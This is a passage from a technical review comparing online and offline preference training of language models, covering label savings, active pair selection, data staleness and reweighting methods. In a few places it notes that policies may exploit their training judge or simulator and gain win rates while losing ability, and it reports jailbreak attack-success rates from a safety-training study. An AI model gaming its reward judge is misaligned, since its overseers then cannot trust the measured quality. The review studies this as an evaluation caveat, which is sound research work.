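In a further run, PaLM 2-XS, which was no larger than the policy, replaced PaLM 2-L as the judge. Human raters then gave the online model's summaries an average of 3.41, about the same as the 3.46 for offline DPO with human labels. Most of the online model's lead on summaries therefore depended on a strong judge. Fresh responses may still have helped by making up for a judge that was presumably worse than the human labellers.

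Guo and colleagues also trained a policy with online DPO, using the same fixed reward model as in their standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback. This policy did better than the one from standard reinforcement learning, but it won less than 30% of comparisons with the online DPO policy whose responses PaLM 2-L had judged directly. Both online DPO policies trained on their own newly sampled responses, so sampling can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the reward model staying fixed while the policy changed, though the reward model may have been a weaker judge from the start.

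The online models also wrote longer responses, which raters often favour. When the researchers grouped summaries by length, online DPO still scored higher than the other methods within each group.

More recently, *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the AI judge's choice between two responses with a numerical score. The paper reports better results than with online AI preferences, based on GPT-4-Turbo's judgments and MT-Bench, and closer agreement between AI and human judgments. This is another sign that the form of the judge's feedback can matter as well as which responses it sees, but it is not a repeat of the comparison with offline training.

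In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared offline DPO with PPO. According to Tajwar and colleagues, PPO did better on many practical tasks, and DPO could end up favouring responses outside its data. But the methods differ in more than sampling, since PPO also uses a separate reward model and a different loss. Tang and colleagues add that Xu and colleagues concentrated on improving PPO's implementation. Any of these could account for part of PPO's lead.

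To address DPO's weaknesses, Xu and colleagues proposed repeated rounds of training on new responses from the reference model. Tajwar and colleagues recommend sampling from the current policy instead, because the reference model may almost never write the best responses. Their evidence suggests the choice should matter a great deal when the reference model rarely writes good responses, but little when it often does.

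### Safety training with pairs from one model or several

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers' common assumption that responses from a stronger model make better training data holds for safety. The study fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on a mixture of general and safety examples. It then trained each model with DPO for three passes over 10,000 pairs. The arms used the same prompts but drew their responses from different sources.

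In three arms, a reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt. The candidates came from the model being trained, the six models together, or a pool of eleven that also included GPT-4o and four larger open models. Another three arms used no judge and always treated an outside response as the winner and the trained model's own response as the loser. The outside response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the dataset's human-preferred answers. A final arm kept the dataset's original pairs and human labels.

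The researchers then gave each model 100 harmful requests. In their main measure, an attack succeeded if GPT-4o gave the response the worst possible harm score. They also report a second measure, which counts any response without standard refusal phrases as a successful attack. The table averages their results over the six models, and lower numbers are better.

| Source of the pairs | Attack success, GPT-4o measure | Attack success, keyword measure |
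|---|---|---|
| The trained model's own responses, ranked by the reward model | 14.3% | 54.2% |
| Pool of eleven models, ranked by the reward model | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 25.7% | 73.7% |
| Pool of six models, ranked by the reward model | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 53.8% | 77.3% |
| A larger open model's response over the model's own | 54.8% | 85.0% |
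| Human-preferred response over the model's own | 56.5% | 85.7% |

The arms without a judge did worst, but this may be due to their labels as much as their responses. Nobody checked whether GPT-4o's answer was safer than the model's own for each prompt. A policy can fit such labels by learning to recognise GPT-4o's style. This seems to have happened, since the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps and a simple linear classifier could tell winners from losers nearly perfectly.

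Wang and colleagues tried to find which difference between winners and losers the policy was using in the pairs with human-preferred winners. Matching the average lengths of winners and losers reduced attack success only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting differences raised it to 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt raised it to 53%. The policy must have been using some other difference, or several at once.

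The three arms with a reward model give the fairest comparison of response sources. Among them, pairs from the model's own responses gave the lowest attack success on the GPT-4o measure for all six models, but the size of the advantage varied widely. Attack success for Llama-2-7B was 10% with the model's own responses and 25% with the pool of eleven. For Qwen2-7B it was 27% and 30%, a difference of three requests.

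The keyword measure reverses the order for five of the six models, with the pool of eleven doing better than the model's own responses, and shows the two doing equally well for Llama-3.1-8B. The measures may disagree partly because of how refusals are worded. In one published example, the model trained on the pool apologised and claimed that it lacked the necessary skills, while the one trained on its own responses called the request inappropriate for the platform. GPT-4o scored the second refusal better, but a search for standard phrases could easily miss it. The GPT-4o measure is probably closer to actual harm, but the reversal makes the ranking less certain.

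On general benchmarks of knowledge, common-sense reasoning and truthfulness, each model's average score varied by no more than 0.02, whichever pairs it trained on. These benchmarks may be poor at detecting the effects of preference training, so the results don't show that the source of the responses is irrelevant outside safety.

The models in this study wrote their responses once, before DPO began, so the results concern the source of fixed pairs, not the effect of sampling new responses during training. The results also differ from those of Razin and colleagues, whose chat models refused less often after training on their own responses, most of which were refusals. The starting models may explain the difference. The models of Wang and colleagues had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so their samples were more likely to include both a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt,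 which would give the reward model a real difference in safety to label.

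## How many labels online training saves

Experiments that give every method the same labels can show that fresh responses help, but not how many labels they save. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure the saving, and reported in March 2026 that online training with fewer than 20,000 simulated labels had matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Several causes contribute to this measured tenfold saving. The researchers expect the advantage to reach a thousandfold once the online method has a million labels, but that is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

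### Four ways to spend the labels

All the policies in the experiment started from the same SFT version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, an open Google model. The prompts came from an internal collection covering writing, coding, science, reading comprehension and other topics. The researchers used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning the methods and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences simulated the labellers. It scored both responses and sampled the winner using the Bradley-Terry probability. Labels arrived in batches of 64, one for each prompt, and the four arms used them differently.

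| Arm | Which pair gets the label | When the models train |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random responses from the SFT model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random responses from the latest policy | From scratch after every 400 batches, on all labels so far |
| Online | Two random responses out of sixteen from the current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed | The two out of sixteen whose outcome an ensemble of reward models predicts least consistently | After every batch |

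For the evaluation, each trained policy and the SFT model answered the held-out prompts, always choosing the most likely next token. The same simulator then calculated the probability that the trained policy's response would beat the SFT model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

### The update rule and the "affirmative nudge"

In every arm, labels train a reward model, whose predictions then train the policy. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, as online DPO does. The best version of this beat offline RLHF but performed much worse than their online method with a reward model.

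For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the main part of the online update is

$$\Big(p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the reward model's predicted chance that $y$ wins. The gradient points in the direction that makes $y$ more likely, and the bracket determines whether the policy moves that way or the opposite way, and how far. A second term pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent parameters. Standard RLHF ties the policy to the frozen SFT model, but this anchor follows the policy, so it limits the speed of change more than the total distance.

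Each pair enters the update twice, once in each order. If the predicted chance that one response wins is 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the likely winner gets a push of +0.3 and the likely loser gets −0.3. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ (an invented value), the pushes become +0.35 and −0.25.

Without this small addition, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

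The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works. One possible reason lies in how the policy generates responses for training, which is to sample only from the five likeliest tokens at each step. Making such responses slightly more likely, whether they win or lose, moves probability from all the other tokens to those five. That would counteract the leak of probability into responses that nobody has judged, which repeated downward pushes on losers can cause. (If the policy sampled from all its tokens, raising the probability of random samples would have no effect on average.)

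### Choosing the pair that the ensemble disagrees about

The information-directed arm adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases the model's size by less than 5%. Each member of the ensemble combines a fixed random network with a trained one. The random networks make the members' predictions differ at first, and training makes the predictions more similar on comparisons like those already labelled. Wide disagreement on a comparison therefore suggests that the existing labels are not enough to predict its outcome.

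The 16 responses to each prompt form 120 possible pairs. The method selects for labeling the pair where the predicted probability that one response beats the other has the largest variance across the ensemble.

The four-response policy from earlier shows the effect. Suppose all four members of an ensemble give A and D a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, but their rewards for the rare response C are −1, 0, 2 and 3.

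| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins, by member | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.73, 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | 0 |
| C against A | 0.27, 0.50, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.078 |
| C against B | 0.12, 0.27, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.099 |

The method would select C and B for comparison. If C wins, Bayes' rule changes the four members' weights from 25% each to 6%, 13%, 37% and 44%, which raises their weighted average score for C from 1 to about 2, its true reward. Comparing B with A would leave the weights unchanged, whichever response won. The real method adjusts each member by gradient steps instead of reweighting them.

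The average prediction for C against B is 50%, the same as for two copies of one response. The variance distinguishes the two cases, because every member would predict 50% for the copies, while their predictions for C against B differ. In a real example from the paper, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

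Selection also gets more labels for rare responses. Two random samples from the four-response policy include C 2% of the time, but 16 samples include it 15% of the time, and the method then almost always picks a pair containing C. The same number of labels therefore includes about seven times as many comparisons involving C. But selection can't help if C never appears among the samples.

### What the tenfold saving includes

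The information-directed arm achieved the tenfold saving. The paper presents the arms' win rates only as curves and gives no figure for how much of the saving came from online updating and how much from choosing pairs. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the curves show that periodic and plain online training helped but did not close the gap.

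The periodic arm can't explain the saving at 20,000 labels, because it is identical to the offline arm until its first refresh, which comes after 400 batches, or 25,600 labels.

Even the difference between the offline and plain online arms has several possible causes. The offline arm updates its policy on one random pair per prompt. The online arm uses the labelled pair plus the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. It also trains on high- and low-scoring responses to another 64 prompts that receive no labels, and it includes the nudge in its updates. A developer could also do all of this with a fixed reward model. Asghari and colleagues tuned each arm by trial and error and may have tried some of these changes offline, but they don't report a comparison.

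The online arms use extra prompts and samples, so they generate about 32 responses per label, compared with four in the offline arm. But when the win rates match, the total numbers of responses are similar, with roughly 640,000 for 20,000 online labels and 800,000 for 200,000 offline labels.

A more serious limitation is that the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so any policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would get a higher win rate. The online arms may have been better able to do this, because they kept getting labels on their latest responses, while the offline arm had only labels on old ones. The noise in the simulated labels also has exactly the Bradley-Terry form that the reward model assumes, and the noise in human labels probably doesn't.

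The comparison also does not show how offline data from other models would perform, because the offline labels were for responses from the policy's own SFT checkpoint. Using responses from stronger models might have raised or lowered the offline arm's win rate.

Other researchers would find it hard to check the result. The prompts are internal to Google, and the paper says it doesn't aim to give enough detail for reproduction. For example, it doesn't state the size of the nudge.

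### The projected thousandfold saving

To predict results with more labels, Asghari and colleagues fitted the same formula to the offline and information-directed win rates:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ is the number at which the formula gives a win rate of 50%. The constant $b$ sets how fast the loss rate falls, since ten times as many labels divides it by $10^b$.

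Let $N$ be the number of offline labels that would match $n$ online ones. Setting the two win rates equal gives

$$\left(\frac{N}{a_{\mathrm{off}}}\right)^{-b_{\mathrm{off}}}=\left(\frac{n}{a_{\mathrm{on}}}\right)^{-b_{\mathrm{on}}}
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\frac{N}{n}=\frac{a_{\mathrm{off}}}{n}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\mathrm{on}}}\right)^{b_{\mathrm{on}}/b_{\mathrm{off}}}\propto n^{\,b_{\mathrm{on}}/b_{\mathrm{off}}-1}.$$

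The saving therefore grows as a power of $n$ whenever the online curve has the larger exponent. For the saving to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, it must grow 100-fold while $n$ grows 50-fold. It must then be proportional to $n^{1.18}$, since $\ln 100/\ln 50 \approx 1.18$, so the online exponent must be about 2.18 times the offline one. The paper doesn't give the fitted constants, but these two points are enough to calculate the rest of the projection.

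| Online labels | Implied saving | Matching offline labels | Multiple of the largest offline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 29 | 1.5 million | 7 |
| 200,000 | 150 | 30 million | 150 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion | 5,000 |

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve ends at 200,000 labels. Matching the win rate of more than about 20,000 online labels would take more offline labels than that, so any saving beyond this point depends on offline win rates that nobody has measured. The projection for a million online labels extends the online curve by a factor of 5 and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

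Small errors in the fit greatly change the projected saving at a million labels. If the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels is right but the offline exponent is 10% larger than the fitted one, the projected saving at a million labels falls to about 460-fold. If the exponent is 10% smaller, the saving rises to about 2,600-fold.

The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which can't be right if the SFT model already answers some prompts as well as possible. For example, if the SFT model correctly answers a one-word sentiment question, a trained policy that gives the same answer wins only 50% of the time. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, no policy could have a win rate above 95%, however many labels it was trained on.

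It is unclear whether a ceiling would raise or lower the saving. If the fixed reward model stopped the offline arm at a lower win rate than the online arm, no number of offline labels would be enough and the saving would be infinite. The difference in quality could still be small, because even a small lead is hard to match when the offline curve is nearly flat. Such a curve is plausible, since Asghari and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hou and colleagues in which far more preference data brought only insignificant gains for current RLHF methods.

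### Thompson sampling and the savings in SEA

The DeepMind study contrasts its tenfold saving with the two- to fivefold savings in earlier work on active exploration, which means choosing informative responses to label. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these earlier methods, SEA, which builds on Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933.

Thompson sampling handles uncertainty by acting on one plausible guess at a time. SEA keeps an ensemble of 20 reward estimates and draws one at random for each prompt. It then picks the response that this estimate scores highest among 20 from the current policy. In the example with four ensemble members, two prefer B and two prefer C, so the method would pick each half the time. After a label in which C beats B, the reweighted members would pick C 81% of the time. If C kept losing, the method would soon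 stop choosing it.

How SEA chooses the second response depends on who gives the labels. If users of a live product give them, both responses should be good, so SEA draws another ensemble member and picks the response that member scores highest. Paid annotators can read bad responses without harm, so for them SEA picks the response whose predicted result against the first varies most across the ensemble.

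The DeepMind rule chooses among all pairs, but SEA's first response must be the best one under some plausible estimate. SEA therefore won't use a label to compare two responses that score poorly under every plausible estimate.

Liu and colleagues compared these strategies with a purely uncertainty-seeking one. The version for paid annotators produced the best final policy, followed by the uncertainty-seeking strategy. During training, the version for live users gave the best responses and the uncertainty-seeking strategy gave the worst.

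The uncertainty-seeking strategy measured variance in the reward gap instead of the winning probability, so this isn't quite a test of the DeepMind rule. If two ensemble members predict gaps of 3 and 9, they disagree widely about the gap but give winning chances of 95% and 99.99%. A rule based on reward gaps might pick that pair of responses, whereas the DeepMind rule would treat it as almost settled.

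In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Pythia models with about 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model with 8 billion parameters provided up to 50,000 labels and also evaluated the results. SEA needed one-fifth to one-half as many labels as passive online DPO, which uses labels for random pairs. SEA also outperformed passive training with the IPO and SLiC losses, though its improvement was largest with DPO.

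Part of this saving comes from synthetic labels, which the count leaves out. After the first 1,000 samples, members of SEA's ensemble label about 30% of its training pairs. In tests on the smallest model, choosing pairs actively helped, and adding the synthetic labels helped further.

The label savings reported for SEA and DeepMind's method have different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared SEA's active online training with passive online training, so both arms trained on fresh responses with new labels. Asghari and colleagues at DeepMind compared their method with offline training. If choosing pairs also cut the labels needed by a factor of two to five in the DeepMind experiment, the other differences between its method and offline training would account for the remaining factor of two to five. DeepMind's tenfold saving is therefore not evidence that its selection rule is better than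 SEA's.

Both methods also update the policy. An earlier DeepMind paper by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), used labels only to improve a reward model and kept the policy fixed. Choosing both responses in each comparison by Thompson sampling greatly reduced the number of labels needed. But when Liu and colleagues tested a similar method, it stopped improving once the reward model had converged, because the fixed policy did not produce better responses.

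### Leaving some prompts unlabelled

SEA collects labels for about the same share of prompts throughout training, whether or not its ensemble members agree. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) collects labels only for prompts where its ensemble members disagree. Each of the 20 members votes for one of 20 responses, and the method calculates the entropy of these votes, $-\sum_j \hat p_j\log\hat p_j$, where $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$. Unanimous votes give an entropy of 0, an 18–2 split gives 0.33 and an even split between two responses gives 0.69.

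Within each batch, a standard thresholding method separates high scores from low ones. AERO sends the high-scoring prompts to the labeller, choosing pairs as SEA does. For each of the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. These synthetic labels train only the policy, because a reward model trained on its own predictions would reinforce its mistakes. AERO also discards pairs that most ensemble members rate as close to a tie.

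Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA, online DPO and COPO, whose loss is the DPO loss plus a bonus for unfamiliar responses. The table gives totals for three runs per method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, using UltraFeedback prompts.

| Method | Simulated labels | Generated responses | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 192,000 | 384,000 | 67 |
| COPO | 192,000 | 576,000 | 100 |
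| SEA | 135,900 | 3.84 million | 170 |
| AERO | 81,800 | 3.84 million | 160 |

AERO used 57% fewer labels than online DPO and 40% fewer than SEA, but it used 2.4 times as many GPU-hours as online DPO. It saved about 1,200 labels per additional GPU-hour. When both used the same computation, online DPO had the higher win rate up to about 12 GPU-hours, and AERO had the higher win rate after that.

These totals cover the same number of training steps, so they don't show how many labels each method needs to reach the same quality. Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, allow a rough estimate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 40.5% after 38,400 labels, and AERO reached 40.6% after 6,600, so online DPO used nearly six times as many labels. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, online DPO reached 12.9% after 64,000 labels, and AERO reached 13.6% after 6,800.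 For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the ratio was closer to two. Most of these scores come from single runs, so the ratios are uncertain.

AERO's lead over SEA is less clear. On the 8-billion-parameter model, both reached 44.4%, AERO with 18,300 labels and SEA with 27,300. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, neither clearly improved on the starting model, so the saving in labels matters less there. The style-adjusted scores were 17.0 for the starting model, 17.2 for AERO and 15.8 for SEA, with overlapping margins of error.

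Choosing prompts by the ensemble's disagreement helps to explain how AERO saves labels. When Singhal and colleagues instead sent the same share of prompts to the labeller at random, the win rate was lower at every label count they compared.

The other test suggests that AERO still requests too many labels. A single run with a fixed target of requesting labels for 15% of prompts reached a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 labels, while AERO's own threshold led to 63.8–64.6% with about 27,000. The reward model that supplied the training labels also judged these win rates, and in a separate check it agreed with only 76.4% of the ensemble's synthetic labels. The policy can apparently learn even when many labels are imperfect, at least as judged by this reward model.

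### When choosing pairs doesn't help

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Random pairs usually did about as well as selected ones, and sometimes better. Selection also made each cycle of labelling and training about 20 times slower.

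They tested only one selection method, active preference learning (APL). It first picks the prompts for which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. These are the pairs the policy already separates most clearly, whereas the DeepMind and SEA methods pick pairs on which an ensemble disagrees. At the start of training, APL can't rank pairs because the policy still equals the reference model and every implicit reward is zero.

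The result is therefore stronger evidence against APL than against ensembles. It also agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that APL saved many labels on their smallest model but almost none on the largest. XPO, whose loss includes an optimism term, helped slightly on the smallest model but did worse than passive online DPO on the larger ones.

APL did have one advantage when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a safety-specific reward model as judge. Random selection lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a spread of 15.9 points between runs because some runs collapsed completely. APL avoided these collapses and hardly changed accuracy.

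Their experiments also show why a win rate from the training judge is not enough to evaluate a policy. With a weak reward model as judge, some policies had win rates above 70% even though their accuracy on general benchmarks had fallen by more than 10 points. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates from their simulator, so a similar loss of ability would not appear in their results. The simulator is much larger than the policy, which makes it harder to exploit but doesn't rule out such a loss.

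Researchers also disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and reports results at least as good as those of static datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead requests labels for near-ties, because their outcomes are the hardest to predict.

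Comparing close responses and comparing responses with a large gap in quality can both make sense, depending on what the labels are for. Close comparisons are better for measuring small differences in reward, as Chen and colleagues argued. But a policy gains little from learning which of two similarly good responses is slightly better, and a large gap shows more clearly how the policy should change.

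None of the measured savings from DeepMind, SEA or AERO comes from human labels, and nobody seems to have published a replication with people. The earlier human studies at OpenAI and Anthropic gave online and offline methods equal numbers of labels, so they can't show how many more the offline method would have needed to match the online one. Liu and colleagues came a little closer to human conditions in one experiment, where GPT-4o-mini was the labeller. The results were noisier, and the rankings of APL and XPO relative to passive online DPO changed, but SEA still learned fastest. AERO's simulated labeller always gives the same answer to the same pair, and Singhal and colleagues leave noisy and human labels to future work.

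## How often the data must be refreshed and what that costs

DeepMind's online method updates its models after every 64 labels, which is practical with a simulator that labels pairs immediately. With human labellers, collecting 20,000 labels this way would take 313 rounds of sending out pairs and waiting for answers. Larger batches would be easier to organise, but the policy changes as it trains on each batch, so by the end of the batch it is learning from an older version's responses.

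In practice, data can be more or less on-policy, because a policy usually changes little in one update. Staleness measures how off-policy a response is by counting the updates since the policy generated it. It is always zero if the policy generates new responses for every update. If every response comes from the starting checkpoint, staleness grows until training ends.

### Iterative DPO

A common compromise is iterative DPO with large batches. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, start each round with the current policy $\pi_t$ and the same set of prompts:

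1. $\pi_t$ writes two responses to every prompt.
2. A reward model scores both, and the response with the higher score becomes the winner.
3. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, with a frozen copy of $\pi_t$ as the reference model. The result is $\pi_{t+1}$.
4. The next round starts from $\pi_{t+1}$, which writes new responses.

Iterative methods differ in how they pair responses and which reference model they use. The version in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) samples eight responses to each prompt and pairs the best with the worst. Kim, Yun and colleagues keep the original reference model in every round. Replacing it with the latest policy lets the policy move further from the SFT model, because the penalty then limits only the change within each round.

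The data become stale during step 3. The *OPTune* experiments used 48,000 prompts, so with 128 pairs per update (an assumed figure), one pass would take 375 updates. The first update would use fresh responses, and the last would use responses that were 374 updates old. A second pass over the same pairs would roughly double that age.

Stale comparisons are less of a problem for a reward model than for DPO. A labeller's month-old preference for B over A is still evidence of what people prefer, even if the policy no longer generates A. DPO uses the same pair to change the probabilities of A and B directly, which achieves little once the policy no longer generates either response.

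### How much staleness training tolerates

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a 410-million-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and varied how stale its training data became. The policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates at a time. Each run had 256 updates, so the policy generated responses 256 times with $N=1$ and four times with $N=64$. A fixed reward model scored the responses, and a separate 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" model evaluated the results.

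With PPO, $N=2$ worked nearly as well as $N=1$, but win rates fell as $N$ increased further. All the PPO runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so stale responses mainly slowed the policy's progress along it. Online DPO was less sensitive to staleness. PPO did better than online DPO with $N=1$, but online DPO was the only method that still learned much with $N=64$.

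Supervised training on the better of two responses also did worse with stale data, so sampling two responses per prompt can't explain why DPO held up better. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between winner and loser may help. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that a similar supervised loss worked well on shuffled online data. But shuffled data include responses from later, better policies, while stale data come only from earlier ones.

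Larger policies were less affected by stale data. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the $N=64$ run ended close to the best result. Using a larger reward model did not reduce the effect of stale data.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it with DPO on math problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on chat prompts, where a fixed reward model scored the responses. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses. The table gives accuracy on Math500, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 as judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge.

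| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| No refresh (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9% | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| 5 | Not tested | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |

On mathematics, refreshing the data every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. The offline responses came from the model's own starting checkpoint, so the gap of about five points between offline training and training on refreshed data reflects the model's gradual shift away from that checkpoint.

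The chat runs needed more frequent refreshes. They used only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered them all, so refreshing every 100 updates would have meant about three passes over the same pairs. This repetition may have caused some of the instability. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the runs with 1, 5 and 10 updates between refreshes as similar, but the Arena-Hard score was more than seven points lower with 10 than with 1, well outside the reported margins of error.

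### Generating and training at the same time

If slightly stale responses do no harm, a developer can save time by generating responses and updating the policy at the same time. Ordinary online training alternates between the two, which often leaves some GPUs idle. In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate the next batch while others train on the previous one, so the responses are one update old when used.

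Noukhovitch and colleagues used online DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot both synchronously and asynchronously. Both versions had a win rate of 57.2% against human-written responses, as judged by GPT-4o, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On school mathematics problems, a smaller model trained asynchronously reached 52.6% accuracy in 129 minutes, while the synchronous version reached 52.2% in 218 minutes. The researchers call this "68% faster" because they compare speeds; the saving in time is 41%. They acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software would probably outperform their setup, so these savings depend partly on the baseline.

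Using the remaining idle time moved the policy further from the SFT model. When training was the bottleneck, generating four responses to each prompt instead of two and using only the best and worst made training 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version, but the policy moved further from the SFT model to reach the same win rate. When generation was the bottleneck, taking two or three training steps on each batch helped the two smaller models learn more from each response, but also increased their KL divergence.

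Many reinforcement learning algorithms for tasks with checkable answers correct for stale data by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. A few large ratios can then dominate an update. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is only 3.9.

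Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, lower the learning rate when this number falls. This, combined with a correction that reduces the noise in each update, kept training stable with responses 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method reusing old samples matched or beat a standard on-policy algorithm on competition mathematics and programming. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a way to avoid stale data altogether, by overlapping generation and training while staying strictly on-policy. These results are only indirect evidence about preference data, since an automatic checker doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes.

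### Giving less weight to unlikely pairs

A developer who can't generate new responses can still make the existing pairs more useful. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by the product of two weights, one for each response:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so the weight is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its probability is about 2 in 10 billion, but its weight is 0.8. A pair of such responses has a combined weight of 0.64, compared with 0.25 if every token's probability is 0.5. The default version also adjusts for how uncertain the policy is at each token, so that the policy's own responses have weights close to 1.

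Weighted preference optimization (WPO) needs no new responses or labels. Trained on 63,000 fixed UltraFeedback pairs from other models, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 24.4% with WPO, compared with 20.6% with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 33.8% with WPO and 28.2% with DPO.

Most of the gain came from the weight on the rejected response. Using only that weight usually worked about as well as using both, while using only the weight on the preferred response often did worse than plain DPO. This fits the earlier explanation of squeezing, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely response does more harm than good.

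WPO only approximates on-policy sampling. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that an exact correction would use the ratio between the current policy's probability and the source's. If the pairs in the four-response example already came from the current policy, every ratio would be 1 and they would need no correction. Weighting by probability alone would still give "C over A" 1/38 of the weight of "B over A", even though it is already 38 times rarer in the data. WPO reduces this distortion by averaging over tokens and adjusting for uncertainty.

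The exact ratio can become enormous for long responses, and developers usually can't compute it when a proprietary model wrote the data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't fully close the gap with on-policy training. Weighting also can't add good responses that the dataset lacks.

### Regenerating only the poorest responses

*OPTune* reduces the number of new responses in iterative DPO. After each round, it ranks the prompts by reward, generates new pairs only for those with the lowest scores, and keeps the old pairs for the rest. In one round, the lower-scoring half of the prompts accounted for 68.6% of the total gain in reward. Some of that gain would occur without training, because a prompt that got two unlucky samples will usually score higher when sampled again.

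Generating responses took 71.8% of the time in ordinary iterative DPO, training took 28.1%, and scoring took 0.1%. Regenerating a share $\rho$ of the responses therefore makes a round faster by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{0.718\rho+0.282}.$$

This gives speedups of 1.27 for $\rho=0.7$ and 1.56 for $\rho=0.5$, matching those the paper reports. Even with no new responses, the speedup could not exceed 3.5, because training would still take as long.

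Regenerating responses for only some of the prompts did not noticeably reduce quality. After three rounds, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 15.4% with full regeneration, 16.5% with $\rho=0.7$ and 15.6% with $\rho=0.5$. Choosing half the prompts at random gave 15.3%, so this test shows little benefit from the ranking. The ranking had a clearer advantage on another set of 300 prompts. In a small human study, participants preferred *OPTune*'s responses in 24% of comparisons and those from random selection in 15%.

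These experiments used a reward model as judge, so they saved computation but not human labels. If people labelled every new pair, regenerating half the pairs would also halve the number of labels in each later round.

### Updating a reward model without its old data

Collecting labels in more batches also adds computation if the developer retrains the reward model after each batch on all the labels collected so far. If 20,000 labels arrive in ten equal batches and each retraining makes one pass over the data, the developer processes 110,000 labels in total. With 100 batches, the total is about a million.

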